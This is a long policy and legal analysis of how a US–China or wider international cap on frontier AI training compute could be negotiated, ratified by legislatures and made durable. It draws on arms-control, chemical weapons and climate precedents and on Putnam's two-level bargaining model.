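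The IAEA's rule makes decisions fairly easy to reach. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The OPCW's rule, scaled to a board of 35, would have required 24 votes. The threshold therefore affects whether an accused state with many allies can avoid being found in breach.

The IAEA can inspect and report, but it refers serious violations to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto action. This works when the suspected state is a middle power. But the United States and China are the states most likely to break an AI limit in a way that matters, and each could veto any measure against itself. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA could expose their violations but would have to leave punishment to other governments acting on their own.

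The chemical weapons rules offer a better model for inspections. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. A state accused of cheating would therefore need many allies to block an inspection. But no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, probably because publicly accusing another government is politically damaging even when the votes are easy to get.

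The convention also has a quick procedure for technical changes. The Council recommends a change, and members adopt it if none of them objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the change goes to the full conference, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote. Members used this procedure to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals after the attack on Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The first proposal came in October 2018, and Russia objected. The conference later agreed by consensus, and the change took effect in June 2020. Twenty months is quick for a treaty with more than 190 members. But at METR's latest rate of one doubling about every 3.6 months, the length of software task that AI can complete would double more than five times in 20 months.

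Tightening an AI threshold would need a faster process. The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change normally binds every party about six months later, including those that voted against it. The vote must include majorities of both the developing countries and the rest, so neither group can impose a tighter limit on the other.

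### Two governments deciding for nearly 200

An agreement between the United States and China would exclude about four-fifths of the world's people. Most of those people also have little part in smaller international efforts. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, all rich, had joined every initiative, while 118 countries, mainly in the global South, had joined none.

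Poorer states have interests that neither the United States nor China is likely to defend. A country with few doctors may gain more from a capable medical model than the United States would, and so lose more from a strict cap. A cap that is too loose may also hurt it more, because it has fewer security engineers to repair its banks and hospitals after an AI-driven attack. American and Chinese negotiators answer to nobody in that country, so they would have little reason to weigh either harm.

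Giving every state a vote would not entirely solve this. Small delegations can't follow many technical meetings at once, and a government that depends on a rich country for loans may vote as it's told. Countries with no AI industry may also be too willing to vote for a ban, since they would lose little from it. Requiring separate majorities from two groups of states, as the Montreal Protocol does, would help with both problems. For AI, one group could be the states able to train frontier models and the other all remaining states. Both groups would have to approve a higher cap, so states without frontier models could refuse extra risk.

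The Security Council could bind every country much more quickly. In 2004, after the discovery that a Pakistani scientist had sold nuclear technology abroad, its fifteen members ordered every country to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. If the United States and China agreed on an AI threshold, they could impose it the same way with seven more votes, as long as Britain, France and Russia did not veto it. Many states resented the 2004 resolution even though few of them wanted terrorists to have such weapons. They would probably resent an AI resolution more, because it would restrict a technology they hope to develop.

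### Consent from an unelected government

How a government came to power mostly does not matter under international law. Under the Vienna Convention, heads of state and foreign ministers can commit their countries whether or not they were elected. This spares negotiators from having to judge one another's constitutions. The philosopher Thomas Pogge criticises a similar rule that lets whoever controls a country borrow money in its name, because people who never chose the ruler must repay the loan. China's people would likewise suffer from a bad AI agreement signed by a government they could not vote out.

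John Rawls took a more tolerant view in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought a society could deserve equal standing in international agreements without being a democracy, provided it was peaceful, respected basic human rights, and really consulted its members through the groups they belonged to. The Chinese government consults the public on many draft laws, but it imprisons people for criticising the party, so it's hard to see how it could meet Rawls's test as he intended it.

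Arms control suggests that a government's lack of an electoral mandate is a smaller problem for AI agreements than it seems. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish a class of missiles, and destroyed 2,692 of them. Soviet citizens had not chosen their leader in a competitive election, yet the treaty clearly made them safer and took away nothing they had a right to keep. A government needs much less authority to promise to stop threatening people than to impose new duties on them. To the extent that an AI pact only stops the Chinese state from building something dangerous, that state's consent may be enough.

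An AI pact would do more than that, because private companies and universities also train models. Verification (checking that the parties keep their promises) could require a register of chips and inspections of data centres. A ban on dangerous research would go further, and would give an authoritarian government such as China's an internationally approved reason to read scientists' messages and censor their papers. Democracies that asked for such a ban would share responsibility for how Chinese police enforced it.

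Negotiators can reduce this danger by writing rules about machines rather than people. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for without knowing what any scientist thinks. Such a rule would miss a breakthrough that needed only a few chips. Supporters of a research ban would say that missing one could be fatal, so their case for policing ideas depends on how likely such a breakthrough is.

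### The case for a narrow pact

Only a few states can build frontier AI, and a treaty that includes them may protect everyone even if nobody else signs. The 1963 nuclear test ban supports this view. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow that July and took less than two weeks to agree to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They represented three governments, but the fallout they prevented would have landed on people everywhere. More than 100 other states later joined.

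The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt at the UN in 2017, was far more representative. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it, and it has not eliminated any warheads. An AI treaty that 150 countries ratified without the United States or China would probably do almost nothing to stop superintelligence.

The 1963 test ban treaty did not bind France or China, which kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Its three original parties could also veto amendments, and in 1991 the United States and Britain used that position to resist a large group of non-nuclear states that wanted to extend the ban to underground tests. An agreement among a few states can therefore protect others without giving them the power to improve it.

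For AI, "the few who matter" also include more than the two countries whose leaders have met. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips, so a cap enforced through chips would need cooperation from both the Netherlands and Taiwan. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, and Beijing would object to making it a party to a treaty, so even a process open to all recognised states would leave out one of the governments it most needed. If training keeps getting cheaper, more states will be able to build advanced AI. A two-power pact might hold for several years but would become steadily less adequate.

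Whether a narrow pact needs outsiders' permission depends on what it does to them. The United States and China are free to restrain their own developers, and an Indian citizen would have little reason to object to being made safer, though getting new medicines later would be a real loss. India would have a stronger claim to be asked for permission if the pact denied it chips or sent inspectors into its universities. Under the Vienna Convention's general rule, a treaty can't impose obligations on a state without its consent, so the founders have good reason to open the pact to other states before trying to enforce it on them.

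The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how other states can shape a text that two powers drafted. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee of 18 countries. Mexico and others secured stronger promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament, and Italy's objections to a permanent treaty helped limit the initial term to 25 years. The UN General Assembly endorsed the result by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Almost every state eventually joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel did not, and all three built nuclear weapons.

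Many of the states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise on disarmament, which had no deadline and no provision for inspections. A country asked to forgo its own frontier models in exchange for a share in the benefits of American and Chinese ones would have reason to demand a schedule for receiving those benefits, and the right to leave if the two powers raised the capability limit for themselves.

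## How a legislature approves or rejects an international limit

The United States signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, but the Senate did not approve it until the following March, by 83 votes to 15. Such gaps are normal because a signature seldom commits a country to much. Most governments need approval at home before they can ratify an agreement, which means accepting it as binding. Many also need a separate law before the agreement restrains anyone inside the country. An American president can often choose which kind of approval to seek, or seek none. For a limit on AI, that choice would largely determine whether the limit applied to private companies and how easily the next president could drop it.

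Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody in either country may train a model using more than 10^27 operations, that inspectors may check compliance, and that either side may leave on six months' notice. Under American law, the United States could enter this agreement in four ways.

| Route | Votes needed | Legal force at home | Durability | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present (67 if all attend) | Equal to a federal statute if it is meant to apply directly; otherwise it needs an implementing law | Longest on average | By modern practice, the president gives notice |
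| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority in each, and usually 60 senators to end debate | That of the statute approving it | Shorter on average, partly because many are meant to be temporary | The president can probably give notice, but only Congress can repeal the statute |
| Agreement made by the president alone | None | Very limited | Depends on the next president | The president gives notice |
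| Political commitment | None | None | Depends on the next president | The president can stop complying at once |

### Choosing a route

American lawyers reserve the word "treaty" for agreements that go through the Senate, although international law applies it to any binding agreement between states. Two-thirds of the senators present must vote for a resolution of ratification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) explains that the Senate can attach conditions, which the president must accept in order to ratify the treaty. For example, senators might approve the 10^27 cap only on the condition that foreign inspectors never copy a model's files. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, while blocking most bills takes 41.

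Presidents now rarely use this route. The law professor Oona Hathaway and colleagues, writing in Just Security, counted an average of just over 15 treaties approved each year between 1930 and 1999. The Senate approved 15 of the 38 treaties Barack Obama submitted in his eight years. It had approved 163 under George W. Bush, according to Lawfare's *Senate Approves Two More Treaties, Bringing Obama Administration's Treaty Record to Fifteen*. Donald Trump submitted one in his first two years. Hathaway and colleagues estimate that about 93% of American international agreements get no vote in either chamber after negotiations end. Congress authorised many of these in advance, so presidents did not make them all on their own authority.

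An agreement approved by both houses, which lawyers call a congressional-executive agreement, goes through Congress like an ordinary bill. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed this way in 1993 with 61 of the 99 Senate votes cast, five fewer than a treaty would have needed. Hathaway (2008) argues in *Treaties' End* that nearly every agreement now sent to the Senate as a treaty should go to both houses instead. This would be more practical for the AI cap, because one bill could approve the deal, forbid companies to exceed 10^27 operations and pay for the inspectors. A treaty would still need a statute to bind companies, so supporters would have to win over 67 senators and then pass a bill through both houses.

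The president may not be free to choose the form of agreement, however. A 1961 law, as amended, generally bars the executive from obliging the United States to limit its armaments in a "military significant manner" except by treaty or further legislation. This law might well apply if the cap covered the Pentagon's own models, though nobody has tested whether an AI model counts as an armament. The Senate has gone further, declaring when it approved several arms-control treaties that it would consider such limits only as treaties. That declaration is more a warning about how senators will behave than a legal barrier, since, as Mulligan notes, both houses approved the 1972 interim agreement on Soviet and American nuclear missiles. Courts have avoided deciding which route an agreement requires. When opponents of the North American trade deal argued that it should have been a treaty, a federal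 appeals court held that the question was political and not for judges to decide.

### Reaching private companies

The Soviet and American governments owned their missiles, but private companies own most of the computers that could be used to exceed an AI cap. An agreement between two governments therefore doesn't restrain those companies unless American law also binds them.

A treaty can bind the United States under international law without being enforceable in its courts, as the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States violated a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate, and it ordered American courts to review their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused. The Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international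 duty to obey the ruling. But it held that a treaty is not binding domestic law unless Congress has passed a statute to implement it or the treaty itself conveys an intention to be "self-executing" and is ratified on that basis. It also held that Bush could not make the ruling binding on state courts by his own order. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August.

Under the same reasoning, an American company could legally train a model with 10^28 operations even if that put the United States in breach of its agreement with China. Negotiators could try to avoid this by writing that the cap applies directly to companies, but American courts generally don't let a treaty create a crime or authorize spending by itself. A cap without penalties or paid inspectors would not deter much, so Congress needs to pass a law whichever route the president takes.

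An agreement made by the president alone binds companies only in unusual circumstances. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld one that moved Americans' legal claims against Iran to an international tribunal, as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. The Court stressed that Congress had long accepted that presidents could settle such claims. Congress has never accepted that presidents could limit what software companies build, so a company that challenged a presidential cap would probably win. Subject to the law on armaments, the president could still promise China that federal laboratories would keep their models under 10^27 operations and that agencies would not buy larger ones. Losing government contracts would influence some companies, but probably not one that expected to earn far more elsewhere.

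A political commitment could contain the same promises about laboratories and purchases, but it would create no legal duty to keep them, even under international law. It may therefore fall outside the law on limiting armaments, which is an advantage for a president who wants to act quickly.

### What Congress must be told

Congress needs to know about an international deal before it can object to it. The Case–Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the secretary of state to report binding agreements that presidents make outside the treaty process. Since September 2023, amendments have extended this duty to non-binding political commitments that could significantly affect foreign policy. The secretary must send congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees a monthly list of these deals, with the text and legal authority for each, and the State Department must publish most of the texts within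 120 days. The chair or the senior opposition member of either committee can also make a non-binding deal subject to the Act by writing to the secretary. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to obtain the text of an arrangement with El Salvador about detaining people deported from the United States.

An AI cap made as a political commitment would clearly be significant enough to report, but it could go unreported because of two gaps. First, the Act exempts non-binding deals made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. This exemption is substantial. The Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit, according to Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*. Second, officials must write down a binding deal made orally,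 but the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) finds it unclear whether they must do the same for a non-binding one. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit may fall into both gaps.

The State Department also often reports international agreements to Congress late. *International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined 311 agreements and commitments reported between October 2023 and March 2025 and found that nearly a third were late. Congress learned of one almost five months after officials had concluded it. Hollis (2026) notes in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that 88 of the 311 were non-binding, and that the department was generally more punctual with those. The department gave the same legal justification for every non-binding commitment,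 a general statement about the president's power over foreign affairs.

Nixon's main objection is that being told about a deal is different from consenting to it. Congress has sometimes demanded more through what the Congressional Research Service (2023) calls "report-and-wait" laws, which make the president submit a deal and delay it while members decide. Some of these laws let the deal take effect unless Congress passes a measure against it, while others require Congress to approve it. Requiring approval gives Congress much more power because the president can veto a measure of disapproval, as with agency rules.

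### Whether a later president could leave alone

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would leave its defence treaty with Taiwan, as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed their agreement. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979 without a majority opinion. Oxford University Press' *Goldwater v. Carter*, a summary of the case, records that four justices thought the question political, while Lewis Powell thought judges could answer it but that the dispute was not yet ripe for a ruling. In his opinion, published with the U.S. Supreme Court's order, Powell warned that if treaty powers were purely political questions, judges could not intervene even if a president put a defence treaty into effect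 after the Senate had rejected it.

Carter's view has prevailed in practice. Goldsmith and Bradley, in *Can Trump Pull Out of NATO?*, explain that US presidents generally worked with Congress to withdraw from treaties for the country's first hundred years, but have mostly withdrawn without it for about the past century. Bradley (2018), in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*, argues that a president who can withdraw from a treaty without Congress can also withdraw from an agreement approved by both houses. A later president could therefore probably give China six months' notice of withdrawal under any of the binding routes.

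Congress might be able to pass a statute that stops a president from withdrawing from a treaty alone. In 2023 it forbade the president to leave the North Atlantic Treaty without an act of Congress or the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Bradley thinks this law binds the president, because Congress helps make treaties and presidents did not traditionally claim that it had no say in ending them. But in a 2020 opinion on another treaty, the Justice Department concluded that Congress cannot regulate a president's decision to withdraw. It may be that no one has standing to bring the dispute to court. A similar clause could protect an AI cap from a president who disliked it, but it could also keep the United States in the agreement for months after China had started cheating. An exception for proven violations would help, provided the statute specified who decides whether a violation has been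 proven.

Leaving the agreement would not repeal the American statute that carried it out. If the statute forbade training above 10^27 operations, companies would remain bound after the president withdrew from the agreement with China, and only Congress could lift the limit. The president could tell prosecutors to ignore violations, but a company that relied on this would be taking a large risk, since the next administration could prosecute it. Congress could instead write that the cap ends when the agreement does. Industry would probably insist on this, because otherwise American firms might have to stay under a limit that their Chinese competitors had dropped. But it would let the president end the cap by withdrawing from the agreement. How the statute handles this may affect how long the cap lasts more than whether two-thirds of the Senate approved the agreement.

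### Britain, the European Union and China

British ministers negotiate and ratify treaties, but Parliament can object. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must put a treaty before Parliament for 21 days on which both houses sit. If neither house votes against it, the government may ratify. Each objection by the House of Commons starts another 21 days, so the Commons can block a treaty for as long as it keeps voting against it. The House of Lords can only make ministers explain their decision. Ministers can skip this procedure in exceptional cases, and the procedure doesn't cover political commitments.

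In the Act's first 15 years the Commons never voted a treaty down, partly because the Act doesn't guarantee a debate and the government controls most of the timetable. In January 2024 the Lords voted by 214 to 171 that a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda should not be ratified until further safeguards were in place. The government ratified it three months later. Parliament would have more influence over an AI cap through the law needed to apply it. A treaty can't change British law by itself, so Parliament would have to pass a bill before the cap bound Google DeepMind, and members could amend that bill but not the treaty.

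The European Parliament can veto many international agreements. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission usually negotiates an agreement and the Council of national ministers concludes it. Parliament must first consent if it shares the power to make laws on the subject, as it does on AI, which the AI Act demonstrates. It can only accept or reject the text, but the Article entitles it to full information at every stage, so negotiators have a reason to listen to it early.

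The European Parliament has used its veto over international agreements. In February 2010 it rejected a deal giving American investigators access to European bank-transfer data, by 378 votes to 196, and approved a revised version with more safeguards five months later. In 2012 it rejected an agreement on counterfeiting and online piracy by 478 votes to 39, after large street protests, and that agreement never took effect. Governments could avoid a veto by presenting an AI cap purely as foreign and security policy, on which Parliament has no veto, but that would be hard to justify for a rule aimed mainly at companies.

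In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The full congress has nearly 3,000 members and normally meets once a year, so this committee of about 170 does most of the congress's work. Its formal power over treaties resembles the US Senate's, though it needs only a simple majority. But voters can't elect an opposition party to the committee, and the Communist Party's leadership controls its agenda. It appears never to have publicly rejected a treaty the leadership wanted. Its approval of an AI cap would confirm the leadership's decision but add almost no independent check.

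Delay by the committee is just as hard to interpret. China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, then for years described it as awaiting the legislature's review. American negotiators would have reason to read such a delay as the government's own decision. The committee's weakness could also make a promise easier to carry out. The government could order Chinese laboratories to stay under 10^27 operations, or reverse that order, without waiting for a contested vote.

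### The Chemical Weapons Convention

On 24 April 1997 the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. The convention is probably the closest precedent for an AI cap, because it bans something that private industry could make and lets international inspectors into commercial plants.

The convention reached the Senate in unusually favourable circumstances. A Republican president, George H. W. Bush, had signed it, and a Democrat, Bill Clinton, asked the Senate to approve it. The United States was already destroying its own chemical weapons under a 1985 law, so the treaty mostly required other countries to do what Americans had begun. The main chemical manufacturers' association supported it, partly to avoid the convention's trade restrictions on non-members. The convention would also take effect on 29 April whether or not the United States joined,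 which gave senators a deadline. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour.

Before approving the Chemical Weapons Convention, senators removed five proposed conditions that would have made ratification nearly impossible, including one requiring Russia to ratify first. But they kept one that barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. The law Congress passed in October 1998 to carry out the convention also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Critics warned that other governments would claim similar exceptions. A Senate that approved an AI cap would very likely protect model files and classified data centres similarly, and China could then do the same.

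The implementing law took 18 months and the regulations longer, so inspectors did not visit a commercial American chemical plant until 2000. A three-year delay would be much more serious for a limit on AI, but Congress could avoid it by passing the implementing law together with the approval.

Congress copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's very broad definition of a chemical weapon into US law, and prosecutors later used that law to charge a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the car and door handle of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014) because it doubted that Congress had meant the law to cover such a local crime. Diplomats often choose vague language so that everyone can sign, but a criminal statute needs more exact wording.

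Still, the convention has lasted. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023, after five presidents from both parties had kept to the agreement.

### The test ban

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. The treaty needed 66 votes in favour, and only four Republicans supported it.

Some senators who voted no doubted that monitors could detect very small underground explosions. Others doubted that American scientists could keep old warheads reliable without testing them. An AI cap would meet similar objections about hidden training runs and about whether the United States could defend itself against a rival's secret model. The chemical convention was also hard to verify, but the country had already decided it didn't need chemical weapons.

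Poor preparation made the defeat worse. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had refused to move the treaty for two years. Democrats demanded a vote, and the Republican leader suddenly offered to hold one within about two weeks, after opponents had counted enough votes to win. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone the decision, but changing the schedule required every senator's consent, and a few Republicans refused.

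The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and did not resume in the 25 years after the vote. A country can therefore observe a limit that its legislature has rejected. But the treaty's on-site inspections have never been available, because the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states, including the United States, ratify it. Without inspectors, a voluntary halt to large training runs would also leave other countries unable to check compliance on site.

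### The Iran deal

In July 2015, after 20 months of negotiation, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. President Obama made the deal as a political commitment rather than a treaty. His secretary of state, John Kerry, told Congress that it had become impossible to get a treaty through the Senate. That March, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could easily cancel such a deal.

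Congress voted on the 2015 Iran nuclear deal under a report-and-wait law, which had passed that spring by 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. The law gave members 60 days to disapprove. In September the House rejected a motion to approve the deal by 269 votes to 162. In the Senate, 58 members voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two fewer than the rules required. The resolution therefore never reached a final vote, and the deal went ahead although most members of both houses opposed it. If it had been a treaty, it would have needed the support of 67 senators, but only 42 supported it.

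Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. About a year later Iran began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's 3.67% limit. A UN Security Council resolution endorsing the deal did not prevent the withdrawal, though the Carnegie Endowment (2018) argued that abandoning the deal would weaken America's standing to hold other countries to the Council's decisions.

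The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again in January 2026, and Congress did not vote to approve any of these moves, according to Executive Functions' *Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs Powers*. Trump's memorandum with Iran, signed in June 2026, also rests on the president's authority alone.

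### Lasting or attainable

Supporters of the treaty route can point to better evidence than a few famous cases. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, followed 7,966 American agreements made between 1982 and 2012, with methods medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Treaties lasted longer than comparable agreements approved by majorities in both houses. Nyarko attributes this to the political difficulty of winning the Senate's approval. A president who accepts that difficulty shows other governments that the promise is serious.

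Koremenos (2019) replies in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the study counts an agreement as failed when it ends, even if the parties always meant it to end then. Many American executive agreements set the terms of food sales for a few years, and the parties then negotiated new ones. She compares such agreements to treatment for a broken leg, which stops because the leg has healed. In her view, governments facing great uncertainty do better with agreements that last a fixed period. The 1962 coffee agreement divided export quotas among countries whose production was changing fast. Its members could accept the division because it would expire, and they revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983.

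Koremenos's argument is stronger for AI, since a fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Also, the agreements that presidents send to the Senate tend to have wide support already, so Nyarko's comparison can't fully separate the effect of Senate approval from the effect of that support.

A president can still withdraw from a treaty the Senate has approved. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2, and George W. Bush left it in 2002. It approved the 1987 treaty abolishing a class of missiles by 93 to 5, and Trump left it in 2019. Neither president asked Congress. But each treaty had lasted about 30 years, compared with less than three for the Iran nuclear deal. The large majorities probably mattered because they included both parties, so for decades no new president gained much by leaving.

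McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, oppose binding limits. They argue that governments cheat when their security is at stake, that detecting this would require deep access to rivals' models, and that binding the United States would let others catch up. These are good reasons for senators to reject a cap that nobody can check, but they are less convincing as a case against all caps, because counting chips and inspecting large data centres requires much less access than examining models. Senators accepted a chemical weapons treaty with imperfect verification when they thought the alternative was worse.

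How much durability is worth depends on how long the limit has to last. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a treaty has a 10% chance of approval and would last 20 years, while a political commitment has an 80% chance of being made and would last three. The expected durations are similar:

0.1 × 20 = 2 years, and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 years.

If researchers need one year to make advanced systems safe, the political commitment has an 80% chance of giving them that year, as long as companies comply without a law, while the treaty has only a 10% chance. If they need ten years, as Lifland's argument for a long slowdown implies, the political commitment almost certainly fails and the treaty still has a 10% chance. An agreement approved by both houses falls somewhere between the two. It needs about as many senators' votes as the statute needed anyway to bind the companies, so for a cap on private training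 runs, choosing such an agreement gives up little that was otherwise achievable.

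## Bargaining at home and abroad at the same time

How a president chooses to get an AI cap approved also affects what the cap can be, because foreign governments know that American negotiators can deliver only what whoever must approve the deal at home will accept. *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, models this problem as each national leader bargaining at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with the legislators, parties and interest groups whose support the deal needs.

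In Putnam's model, negotiators agree on a text (level I) and then each takes it home for approval (level II). Approval may mean a formal vote or just the acquiescence of a powerful industry or army. People at home can only accept or reject the text, since any amendment would reopen the talks. Putnam calls the set of texts that would pass at home a country's win-set, and a deal needs a text in both countries' win-sets. A government that misjudges its legislature may sign a text outside its own win-set and then fail to get it approved. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the government would have kept its promise if it could.

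Putnam's main example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level. He concluded that neither government would have acted without the other's promise, and that the deal was possible only because a faction inside each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. On this view, an offer from Beijing to slow AI development would help Americans who already want a slowdown, but could not create such a group.

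### How the voting rule can decide the outcome

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a cap on training operations, with each possible cap written as an exponent of ten, so 26 means 10^26. China wants a fairly low cap because American companies have more computing power and would gain most from a high one. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and China's at 15%. The ranges in this table are invented.

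| Who must approve | Caps they accept | Overlap with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | 25.5 to 26.8 | |
| A simple majority in the United States | 26 to 28 | 26 to 26.8 |
| Two-thirds of the US Senate | 27 to 28 | None |

If a simple majority is enough, negotiators can choose any cap from 10^26 to about 6.3×10^26 operations. If the deal needs two-thirds of the Senate, there is no cap both sides would accept, even though China's position and the technology are the same in both cases.

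Negotiators might close the gap by adding something to the deal. China might accept a cap of 10^27 in exchange for more American chips, but chip sales would probably lose some of the senators whom the higher cap had won over. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two governments should stop trying to negotiate a speed and instead agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, at which specified work would slow or pause. Senators who would never vote for a permanent ceiling might accept that.

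Overlapping win-sets also don't produce a deal if the negotiator doesn't want one. Putnam recognised that a leader has his own views and in effect holds a veto. Even if 67 senators and the Chinese leadership accepted the same cap, Trump could decline to propose it.

### When tied hands help

A narrow win-set makes a deal less likely, but it can improve the terms for the side that has it. Thomas Schelling argued this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If a negotiator plainly cannot concede any more, the other side has to choose between the terms on offer and no deal.

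In the invented example, suppose the two governments would normally settle in the middle of the overlap, at 26.4, or about 2.5×10^26 operations. If Congress credibly refused any cap below 26.6, the overlap would shrink to between 26.6 and 26.8, and the middle would be 26.7, or about 5×10^26, twice the original cap. If Congress refused any cap below 27, there would be no overlap and therefore no cap. Bargaining strength from Congress produces a looser limit here, so an American who wants a strict one has little reason to welcome it.

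Warning that a legislature will reject a deal sometimes works as a bargaining tactic. During the talks on the Panama Canal in the 1970s, American officials repeatedly warned Panama that the treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators, and in 1978 the Senate approved it with 68 votes. In December 2015, the final draft of the Paris climate agreement said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. Obama's lawyers feared that this wording would require Senate approval, so his negotiators asked for "should", and nearly 200 governments agreed within hours. Everyone believed the Senate would refuse, wanted the United States in the agreement, and could accept the change.

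Pointing to a reluctant legislature did not win the United States the concession it wanted over the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that did not also commit developing countries to limits. The vote made the constraint clear, but developing countries still refused, and Bill Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate. *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a 1993 collection of case studies that Putnam co-edited, found that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose and seldom gained much when they did. Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff showed in a 1997 model that a legislature more reluctant than the president helps the president in negotiations only if the gap between them is not too large.

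So the tactic seems to work only if the other side believes in the constraint and has room to concede. The Senate's resistance to treaties is credible. It is much less clear whether China has room to concede on AI, since its government has not said whether it would accept a cap, or which one. China would also find it harder to use the tactic itself. Putnam observed that a dictatorship can't easily blame domestic opponents for refusing to concede, and few foreigners would believe Xi if he said that the Standing Committee might vote a cap down.

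### Whether to act at home first

Casar wants Congress to pause frontier development before there is any agreement with China. According to MeriTalk, he told a Washington summit in September that the pause should accompany an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China". He argued against waiting for the treaty because American guardrails would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. He said they would also slow Chinese companies, which train their models partly on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. At another event, covered by Common Dreams (2026), he said that export controls could slow them further. Sanders urged Trump and Xi at the same event to negotiate an AI treaty, which he compared to the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

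Republican leaders think acting first would give China the lead. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told the same summit as Casar that it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to follow out of altruism. He added that a bipartisan bill might have to wait until 2027. Mike Johnson, the Speaker, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. His position is a little softer than the quotation suggests, because he was objecting to haste and was willing for Congress to meet AI executives.

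Trump went further and rejected the slowdown itself. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Two weeks later he presented a voluntary accord, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of checks: internal controls, a team to test them, an outside evaluator and a committee of the company's board. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI.

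Earlier attempts to lead by example had mixed results. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and governments completed a treaty banning them within three years. The Soviet Union joined the treaty, which had no inspections, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in 1985, but the United States kept testing, and he resumed tests after about 18 months. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. By then the Soviet Union was close to collapse and had its own reasons to want those weapons under control.

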